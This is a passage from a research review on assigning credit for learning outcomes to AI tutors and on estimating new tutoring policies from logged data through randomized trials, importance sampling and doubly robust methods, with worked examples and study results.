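This doesn't separate good choices from bad ones within a session, because all of a student's choices get the same weight. It can also credit choices for results that came from the student. A motivated student may do well whatever activity she chooses, and copying her choices would not make other students motivated. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Islam uses Gaussian processes to weight each choice separately, but the policy tested in class did not use those weights.

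In the classroom trial, students chose an activity for each of 12 problems, and the policy could overrule them. Islam compared the imitating policy with random assignment and with a policy trained on the records of 2,716 students to maximize gains. After exclusions, each of the three groups had 26 or 27 students, and the random group included 11 from the previous year.

| How the program chose activities | Average normalized gain | Student's choice overruled |
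|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful students | 0.69 | 28% |
| Maximizing gains | 0.49 | 67% |
| At random | 0.33 | No choice offered |

The overall difference in normalized gain among the three groups was not significant (p = 0.099). In a one-sided test, the imitating policy did significantly better than random assignment, but its lead over the reward-trained policy could be due to chance (p = 0.11). That lead was just significant on post-test scores adjusted for the pre-test (p = 0.048). Students taught by the imitating policy also spent longer on the tutor, 1.5 hours against 1.1. The trial shows that 244 records can be enough to train a promising policy, but not whether the weighting identified good decisions or students worked harder when the program overruled them less often.

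### Sessions over months

Over a semester, each student produces a few exam scores and a very large number of messages. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, looked for a connection between the two in an introductory AI course at an American university. Students could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini on assignments but not on the three exams. The chatbot's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant.

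Lee and colleagues classified 14,637 of its replies to 203 students on a five-level scale, from no real help to a complete solution. They then predicted each exam score from the student's earlier results and the kinds of messages the student had sent, and checked whether adding the average level of help improved the prediction.

| Exam | Variation explained without level of help | With level of help |
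|---|---|---|
| First | 12.3% | 14.3% |
| Second | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| Third | 24.0% | 25.0% |

None of the improvements was statistically significant. More help was associated with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

The level of help may still affect learning, but these records are poorly suited to detecting it. The chatbot gave a full solution in 55% of replies and an explanation in another 40%, so almost no one received much other help. Only 43 of the 14,637 replies were hints, too few for a developer to learn their value. Averaging each student's roughly 72 replies hides most of the remaining variation. If the levels varied independently, the students' averages would differ by only about a tenth of a level. The automatic classifier also disagreed with human judges on about a quarter of the replies used to test it.

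The level of help was more clearly related to what students did next. After an explanation, they most often asked a question about a concept (41%), while after a full solution they most often asked the chatbot to write something else (30%). The pattern held among students who had made similar requests, although Lee and colleagues can't say that the replies caused it. This gives some support for preferring signals from practice, since an effect visible in the next message may be undetectable in an exam weeks later. But it doesn't show that the students who asked about concepts learned more.

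Sessions also affect each other. If Mira learns to simplify fractions in October, she may get much more from an algebra session in November. An exam in December would show the benefit, but a developer who divided the credit by session date or length would give too much to the November session.

A developer can reduce the problem by varying the teaching from topic to topic. *AI Tutor and Student Outcomes*, a registered trial in introductory microeconomics, assigns students a chatbot for some topics and ordinary materials for others. If an exam has five questions on each of four topics, and a student had the chatbot for two of them, her scores on those two can be compared with her scores on the others, so her general ability cancels out. The method works best when topics are independent. Demand, supply and market equilibrium are related, so a student who learns about demand from the chatbot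 may also do better on equilibrium, even if she studied it with ordinary materials. The comparison would then underestimate how much the chatbot helped.

### The tutor and everything else

A student's results also depend on what happens outside tutoring, and the tutor can change that. Suppose a session teaches a student enough to gain two points on an exam, but leads her to skip a study group that would have gained her three. If the reward is based on a test at the end of the session, the tutor gets credit for the two points, even though the student will score one point lower than she would have without the session.

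A large trial at the University of Maryland found signs of this. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in many subjects. The researchers randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025 (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Among classes taking the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the university's learning platform by 0.90 SD. The estimated drop in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

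Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a detailed account on a Romanian technology site, reports that only 14.6% of students with access to the assistant ever opened it, and about 40% of these opened it only once. In the same-course comparison, the average grade was 4.1 points lower out of 100. If the assistant had affected only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 28 points on average, which is hard to believe. Either it also affected students who never opened it, or part of the estimated drop comes from chance differences between the instructors who received it and those who did not.

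The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggests one way it could have affected the others. She says in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable, leading students to use other AI tools. Students with access also seem to have spent less time in office hours and with classmates. A record of conversations with the assistant would not show any of these changes.

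The size of the effect is uncertain. Thirty instructors are a small sample, however many students they teach, and instructors differ in how they teach and mark. Across all courses, grades fell by 2.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Participation also fell sharply in the full sample, but activity on a learning platform is only a rough measure of studying. Playtech reports no significant difference in how many assignments students handed in.

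A tutor doesn't always displace other work. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they studied a textbook for a test. Access raised scores by 0.23 SD without reducing students' reading effort. Students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who had to read alone first. However, the study session was short, and students had no study group or office hour to skip.

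Without randomization, the tutor can also get credit for other people's work. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, a maths practice site used by 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less. The more frequent users may have been more motivated, or had parents who made sure they practised, so a developer who rewarded Goblins for the difference could also be rewarding it for the students' motivation or their parents' efforts.

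### What randomization can identify

Randomization can separate the tutor's contribution from these other influences, but what it reveals depends on what the developer randomizes.

| Randomized | Example | What the comparison identifies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single turns | Hints on CK-12 | The average effect of one action, given how the tutor behaves afterwards | Effects of using the action consistently |
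| Sessions | LearnLM on Eedi | The effect of one session | Benefits and harms that build up over months |
| Students | Problem order in the Taipei course | The effect of a whole policy on a student, including any change in how that student studies | Which action helped, and effects shared with classmates |
| Whole classes | The assistant at Maryland | The total effect, including effects between classmates | Which action helped |

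The measured value of an action depends on how the tutor behaves afterwards. If the tutor always reveals the answer two messages later, a randomized comparison of a hint and a question will suggest that the choice makes no difference. The same choice might matter a great deal with a tutor that waited longer before revealing the answer. As training changes the tutor's policy, the developer has to measure the value of each action again.

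Spillover between classmates causes a different error. Suppose a new tutor raises the scores of students who use it by 4 points, and what those students explain to their classmates raises the classmates' scores by 1 point. A trial that randomizes students within the class will find a benefit of only 3 points. Bingley, Dietrichson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few* that most tutoring trials use this design, which cancels out any effect on classmates.

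When the spillover is harmful, the trial can make a harmful tutor look beneficial. For example, if half of a class gets a tutor and group study then collapses, everyone might lose 3 points. If the tutor gives its own users 1 point back, they end up 2 points worse off and their classmates 3 points worse off. The trial would show a 1-point benefit from a tutor that harmed the whole class, and training on that comparison would reinforce the harm.

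Randomizing whole classes avoids this but takes many more students, because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar results. The number required grows by a factor of

1 + (class size − 1) × share of the variation that lies between classes

With 25 students per class and 10% of the variation lying between classes, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Detecting an effect of 0.15 SD would then take about 1,220 students per group instead of 360, or 49 classes with the tutor and 49 without. Each class also provides evidence about only one version of the tutor, so a developer could run a trial this large for a finished tutor but hardly for each update.

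### A trial with known answers

All the methods for splitting up a final score are hard to check in teaching, because nobody knows how much each action really contributed. In a game, researchers can compare the inferred reward for each step with the true one. For a tutor, they could run a trial that randomizes a few actions to measure their effects, then check whether the methods recover those effects.

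Researchers could recruit 100 classes of 25 students and give the tutor to half of the classes, chosen at random. In the classes with the tutor, they would vary a few tutoring moves that experts expect to matter, such as asking for an attempt before giving a hint or ending with questions on old material. The tutor would make each move at 80% of the opportunities for a random half of the students and at 20% for the rest. All 2,500 students would take the same unaided test at the end of the semester, and the researchers would record attendance, homework and use of other AI tools.

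With a good pre-test adjustment, the 1,250 students who had the tutor would be enough to detect differences of about 0.11 SD between students whose tutor used a move often and those whose tutor used it rarely. These differences would serve as the answer key. Classmates would be in different groups, so the researchers should test only moves that students are unlikely to pass on to each other, or compare classes where a move was common with classes where it was rare.

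Before seeing the results, other researchers would apply InferNet, Gaussian processes and plain whole-session rewards to records from the previous year, when the tutor chose its own moves. Each method would predict how much every move should raise the final score. Using these earlier records is important because randomized records make credit assignment easier than usual.

If one of the methods ranks the moves correctly and gets their sizes roughly right, developers can use it to train a tutor on final scores, at least for choices among a few moves. If all of them fail, developers would do better to randomize the moves directly or to use simulated students for the details of wording. The comparison between classes with and without the tutor matters in either case. If the classes with the tutor do worse, as at Maryland, developers should find out what students have stopped doing before training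 the tutor further.

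## Whether logged data can replace new trials

Tutoring platforms already store millions of records of what a tutor did, how the student responded and, in some cases, what the student later scored. If a developer could use these records to estimate how well a new policy would have taught the same students, they wouldn't need to write a new test or wait a month for results. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. It works well when a tutor makes a single decision from a short list, but it quickly becomes unreliable over a long series of decisions.

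### Reweighting past students

Suppose an earlier tutoring model gave each student either a worked example or a hint, chosen at random with equal probability. The example raises a student's score by 5 questions on average and the hint raises it by 3, though the developer doesn't know this. A new policy would choose the example 80% of the time, so its true average gain would be (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 3) = 4.6 questions.

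The developer can estimate this figure from the old records by counting some students more heavily than others. Each student gets an importance weight:

weight = probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Students who got the example have a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and those who got the hint have 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The estimate is the average of weight × gain. If equal numbers of students got each kind of help, this comes to (1.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3) / 2 = 4.6, which is correct.

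A small sample can give a much worse answer. Suppose the coin gave three of four students the example, and they gained 6, 5 and 4 questions, while the fourth got the hint and gained 3. The estimate is then 6.3, more than any student gained. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights (5.2) instead of the number of students, which gives 4.8. This version is slightly biased in small samples, but its estimate always falls within the range of the students' gains. Ruan and colleagues used it to choose among 108 ways of training the fixed policy for their second study, and it favoured one that imitated the choices their tutor had already been making.

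When a tutor makes several decisions, the weights multiply. If π is the probability that the new policy would take an action in the student's situation at the time, and β is the probability that the old policy would, a student's weight after T decisions is

w = (π₁ / β₁) × (π₂ / β₂) × … × (π_T / β_T)

and the weighted estimate for N students with gains R₁ to R_N is

(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

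To use these formulas, the developer has to know how likely the old tutor was to take each action. Many platforms never saved these probabilities, but a developer can sometimes estimate them from how often the tutor took each action in similar situations. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that these estimates often give a more accurate result than the true probabilities, because they correct for chance variation in how often the tutor took each action. In the example, three-quarters of the students got the worked example, so the weights become 0.8 / 0.75 and 0.2 / 0.25, and the plain average is 4.6 again.

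The old tutor must also have had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. Pix, a French platform for digital skills, gives every student the same first exercise, so researchers can't tell from its records how a different first exercise would have worked. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) had to leave that exercise out when they tried to learn better policies from the records of three platforms, including Pix, in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*.

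### How quickly the evidence runs out

Multiplying the weights across choices makes students' total weights very unequal. If the old tutor chose between two options at random ten times per student, and the new policy would choose one of them with probability 0.8 each time, a student who got the new policy's more likely option all ten times has a weight of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, while a student who never got it has a weight of about 0.0001. A few students therefore largely determine the estimate.

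The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted students who would give an equally precise average. It equals the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example, each decision divides it by 1.36.

| Decisions per student | Largest weight | What 1,307 students are worth | Logged students needed to match 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 961 | 4,400 |
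| 6 | 17 | 207 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 110 | 60 | 69,000 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 3 | 1.5 million |

The last column is based on 3,200 students per group, the number a trial needs to detect a difference of 0.05 SD with a good pre-test adjustment. With ten decisions, the developer would need the records of 69,000 students to estimate the new policy's results as precisely as by teaching 3,200 students with it.

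Among 1,307 students, one or two would match the new policy's preferences on all ten decisions, and each would carry about 8% of the total weight. If one of them scored a standard deviation too high by chance, the estimate would rise by about 0.08 SD, which is more than the difference the developer was looking for.

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, suggest checking an estimate made from logged data by removing records one at a time and showing experts those that change it most. A teacher might notice, for example, that one of these records came from a student who had clearly copied the test answers. They also point out that in areas such as healthcare, even the best estimation methods of the time often failed to tell obviously good policies from obviously bad ones.

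Usable records become even scarcer if the new policy always makes the same choice in a given situation. Suppose the old tutor chose at random among three actions, ten times per student. Only one student in 59,049 would match the new policy all ten times, so the chance that none of 1,307 students match is 98%. The plain estimate of the policy's gain would then be zero. In the other 2% of cases, a single match would give an estimate 45 times that student's gain. The estimate is right on average, but a worse policy that resembles the old tutor would nearly always look better. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call this unfair and show that the method can select the worse of two policies more often than not. The method can also favour policies whose sessions end early, because short sessions involve fewer multiplications.

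### Free text and unrecorded reasons

A language model makes a decision at every word. Suppose that, at each word, the old model chose between two words with equal probability, while the new model chooses them with probabilities of 55% and 45%. The effective sample size then falls by a factor of 2.7 after one 100-word message and by a factor of about 440 million after 20 such messages. A platform with a billion saved sessions of that length would have the equivalent of two or three students.

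If the new model prefers one word by only 51% to 49%, records of 20 messages keep about 45% of their value. A developer could therefore use saved conversations to evaluate a very small change to the model, but such a change would probably affect learning too little to detect. Many chatbots also discard unlikely words before choosing one, so the old model may have had no chance of writing some of the new model's messages.

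More records can't fix the bias that arises when the old tutor chose its actions for reasons nobody recorded. Suppose half of a human tutor's students look confused. Whatever the tutor does, confused students get 2 more test questions right after tutoring, and the others get 6 more right. The tutor gives hints to 80% of the confused students and 20% of the others, and asks the rest a question. The platform saves the tutor's messages but not the students' faces. In its records, students who got hints gained 2.8 on average, and those who were asked a question gained 5.2. A new policy of always asking questions would appear to raise the average gain from 4.0 to 5.2, although choosing questions over hints makes no difference to any student's gain.

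Software tutors can avoid this problem because they usually base their choices on information they can also save. On many platforms, however, students pick some of their own exercises, and they know things about themselves that the platform doesn't record. A student may choose a hard problem because a friend has just explained the method. Girard and colleagues note that students' own choices may explain part of the pattern in their records.

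### Adding a model of the student

The direct method is an alternative to reweighting past students. A developer trains a statistical model to predict the gain from each action, then averages its predictions over the actions the new policy would choose. This uses every record and avoids huge weights, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the model.

The direct method and weighted importance sampling can disagree widely, as Girard and colleagues found with one set of records from ASSISTments. They derived the best policy according to a simple model in which a student's chance of success depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the exercise's difficulty. The direct method predicted that this policy would do 21% better than the platform's existing choices, while weighted importance sampling predicted 16% worse. The model had fitted this platform's students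 poorly and, judging by the records, overestimated how often they would succeed on harder exercises.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. It starts with the model's prediction for the new policy and adds a correction based on how wrong the model was about real students:

estimate = predicted gain under the new policy + average of [weight × (actual gain − predicted gain)]

In the four-student example, suppose a model predicts a gain of 4 from a worked example and 3 from a hint. Its prediction for the new policy is (0.8 × 4) + (0.2 × 3) = 3.8. The students who got the example gained 6, 5 and 4, so the predictions for them were too low by 2, 1 and 0. The prediction for the fourth student was correct. The average weighted error is 1.6 × 3 / 4 = 1.2, which makes the final estimate 3.8 + 1.2 = 5.0. This is much closer to the true value of 4.6 than the 6.3 from importance weights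 alone.

The doubly robust method gets its name because, with enough data, its estimate is right if either the model or the old tutor's action probabilities are right. But it still multiplies weights over a long session, so a small error in the model can become a very large correction. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill developed a new estimator from this idea and found that its squared error was often many times smaller than that of earlier methods.

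Another way to guard against a faulty model is to use several. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill proposed this in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), as a way of predicting whether a new teaching strategy is worth the expense of an experiment. Each policy teaches simulated students built from different theories of learning, and the developer looks for one that does well with all of them. The results might look like this, with invented gains:

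| Policy | Students who never forget | Students who forget | Students who need prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tutor | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| New policy A | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| New policy B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

A developer who used only the first model would choose policy A, which does worse than the current tutor under the other two models. Policy B is the safer candidate for a trial. The matrix doesn't require importance weights, so it can be used for long sessions, but it won't reveal an error that all the models share. If none of the simulated students ever gets bored, a dull policy may score best under every model.

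### Two checks against real students

In the most encouraging test, a tutor made six decisions per student. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) studied Refraction, a game in which players learn about fractions by splitting laser beams to power spaceships. For about six weeks, the game randomly chose which concept to teach next to about 11,300 players. The rules allowed 560 orders of concepts.

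Mandel and colleagues used these records to compare many kinds of policy, most of which adapted to the player. Because the mix of players changed over time, for example during school holidays, they trained each policy on data from some weeks and evaluated it on data from others. They then randomly assigned 2,000 new players to four policies. The adaptive policy that had looked best in the records earned 32% more reward than either random choice or the order the game's designers carefully planned. All four policies' results fell within the ranges predicted from the records.

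The reward was one point for each concept a player completed after the first, so the study measured persistence more than learning. Players earned these points as they played. A point earned after the second decision can depend only on the first two decisions, so its weight has two factors instead of six. This shortcut doesn't help when the only reward is a test at the end.

*HOPE* (Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2023) addressed that harder case using records from 1,307 computer science students who learned probability with a tutoring program over seven semesters. For each of ten problems, the program decided whether the student should solve it alone, study a solution or work through it with the program. The only reward was a version of normalized gain that divides by the square root of the possible improvement, so it exaggerates small changes near full marks less than the usual formula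 does.

In the first six semesters, the program chose at random among the three options, which the study calls an expert policy. Gao and colleagues used those records to train three new policies and predict their results. In the seventh semester, students used either random choice or one of the new policies, labelled A, B and C here. Policy A did best, with an average gain of 0.167 compared with 0.054 for random choice (p = 0.04). B's gain was 46% lower than A's and C's was 60% lower, and neither differed significantly from random choice.

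| Method of prediction | Policy predicted to be best | Average error in predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, two versions | B | 6.42 |
| Weighted importance sampling, two versions | B | 0.22 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, a direct method | B | 0.10 |
| DualDICE, a direct method | No difference | 0.33 |
| Doubly robust | C | 18.5 |
| Weighted doubly robust | C | 1.63 |
| MAGIC, a combination of methods | C | 17.3 |
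| HOPE | A | 0.03 |

None of the nine standard estimators chose policy A. The eight that named a winner also predicted that it would do significantly better than random choice, which did not happen in the classroom. These predictions came from resampling the same records many times, which can't reveal an error that affects all the records. No student's gain can exceed 1 on this scale, so estimates with average errors of 6 or 18 were meaningless as numbers. The only reward came at the end, so plain importance sampling gave the same result with or without Mandel and colleagues' shortcut.

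HOPE first infers a reward for each step from the final gain. It then identifies the moments when the choice of action seems to matter most and replaces the inferred reward at those moments with an average from five similar students. Finally, it applies weighted importance sampling. Its estimate for policy A was 0.176, close to the actual value of 0.167.

This is promising, but the study compared only four policies, so random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Policy A's advantage over random choice would also no longer be significant after correcting for the testing of three new policies. HOPE ranked the four policies no better overall than plain importance sampling, as both had a rank correlation of 0.8. A version of HOPE that averaged rewards from randomly chosen students instead of similar ones also picked policy A, so careful matching may not explain HOPE's success.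 A test would be more convincing if it included more policies and the researchers published their predictions before the semester began.

### Recent work with logged records

Girard and colleagues avoid long chains of decisions by treating each exercise as a separate choice of difficulty. They used about 3.8 million answers from nearly 140,000 students, drawn from Pix, two ASSISTments datasets and RoboMission, a programming game. Each policy has just five adjustable numbers, which determine how difficult exercises should be for a student of a given ability and how much that difficulty should vary. They had to estimate from the records how likely each platform was to choose each difficulty.

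No new students have tried the best policies, but on records from students not used in training, these policies raised the estimated reward by 38.9% for Pix, 23.8% for the 2015 ASSISTments data and 22.5% for RoboMission. The improvement was only about 7% on the 2009 ASSISTments data, where the old system had given everyone exercises of similar difficulty and so left little evidence about other choices.

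The reward is also very different from a learning gain. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct answer earns the difference in difficulty between that exercise and the platform's easiest one. Girard and colleagues chose this to keep exercises challenging but achievable. Because the reward depends on the easiest exercise, the ideal exercise for the same student can differ between platforms. For a student in the middle of the ability scale, the ideal exercise under this reward is one they have a 47% chance of solving if the platform is modeled on the 2015 ASSISTments data, but one they have a 73% chance of solving on Pix, because Pix's easiest exercises are much easier.

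The policies also relied on ability estimates drawn from each student's complete record, including later answers. A live system has much less information about a new student. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by choosing a policy from the information available when a student starts. The method sorts past students into groups with similar starting points, estimates which policy would have worked best for each group, and gives a new student the policy chosen for the group they resemble.

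The study tested its method on a probability course with 1,288 students over six semesters, using the first five to choose policies for the sixth. Each student worked through 12 problems, with three options for each. The study reports that the method improved learning by 208% over the policy designed by the lecturers. The clearest benefits were in two low-performing groups, but these had only 12 and 6 students in the test semester. For the smaller group, the 95% interval for the average gain was 10.1 to 53.3. The other two groups were larger, and their intervals included zero.

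The smaller of the low-performing groups also had just 24 students in the earlier records. If the old and new policies differed as much as in the coin-toss example, 24 students with 12 decisions each would be worth less than one student. Gao and colleagues supplemented each group's records with artificial records from a model trained on the real data. This improved the results in their test, but the artificial records for this group derive from the same 24 students, so they can't provide new evidence about how such students respond to a different policy.

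A policy trained on a large set of records may also choose the same action almost every time. When the reward-trained policy in Islam's classroom trial overruled a student's choice, it nearly always assigned a worked example and never chose working together with the tutor.

### Making a language model's records more useful

Logged data are most reliable when a tutor makes one random choice from a few options and saves the probability of each. The hint records that Schmucker and colleagues collected on CK-12 met these conditions, and policies trained on those records improved practice results for new students.

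A language-model tutor can collect similar records if it makes a few of its decisions at random. At three points in a session, for example, a separate program could randomly choose between asking the student for another attempt and giving a hint, and record the probability of each choice. The language model would then write the message. To evaluate a new rule for these choices, the developer needs weights only for the three choices, not for the thousands of words in the messages, because the same model would write the messages under either rule.

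If the tutor chooses by coin toss at those three points and the new policy makes its preferred choice 80% of the time, 10,000 logged sessions with different students would provide about as much information as 4,000 sessions run under the new policy. That is more than the 3,200 students needed in each group of a trial that can detect an effect of 0.05 SD. A developer can also use the same records to evaluate many policies, whereas a trial needs a new group of students for each one. Every student would still have to take a test, and the records would be much less useful if the developer replaced the language model.

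This approach teaches the tutor when to give a hint but not how to word it. To teach wording, a developer could have the model write two versions of one message in each session and pick one at random. A simulated student could predict the gain from each version, and doubly robust estimation could use real students' scores to correct those predictions. Because each session would contain only one random choice, the weights would stay small. One message has little effect on a final test score, so the developer would still need very many students unless the simulated student's predictions could remove most of the noise.

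A developer who compares hundreds of policies on the same records will tend to pick one that did well by chance. Setting aside some records for a second check reduces this risk, as Mandel and colleagues did with records from different weeks. The chosen policy should then go through a trial with new students, as theirs did. Logged data can reduce the number of policies that need such a trial from hundreds to two or three.
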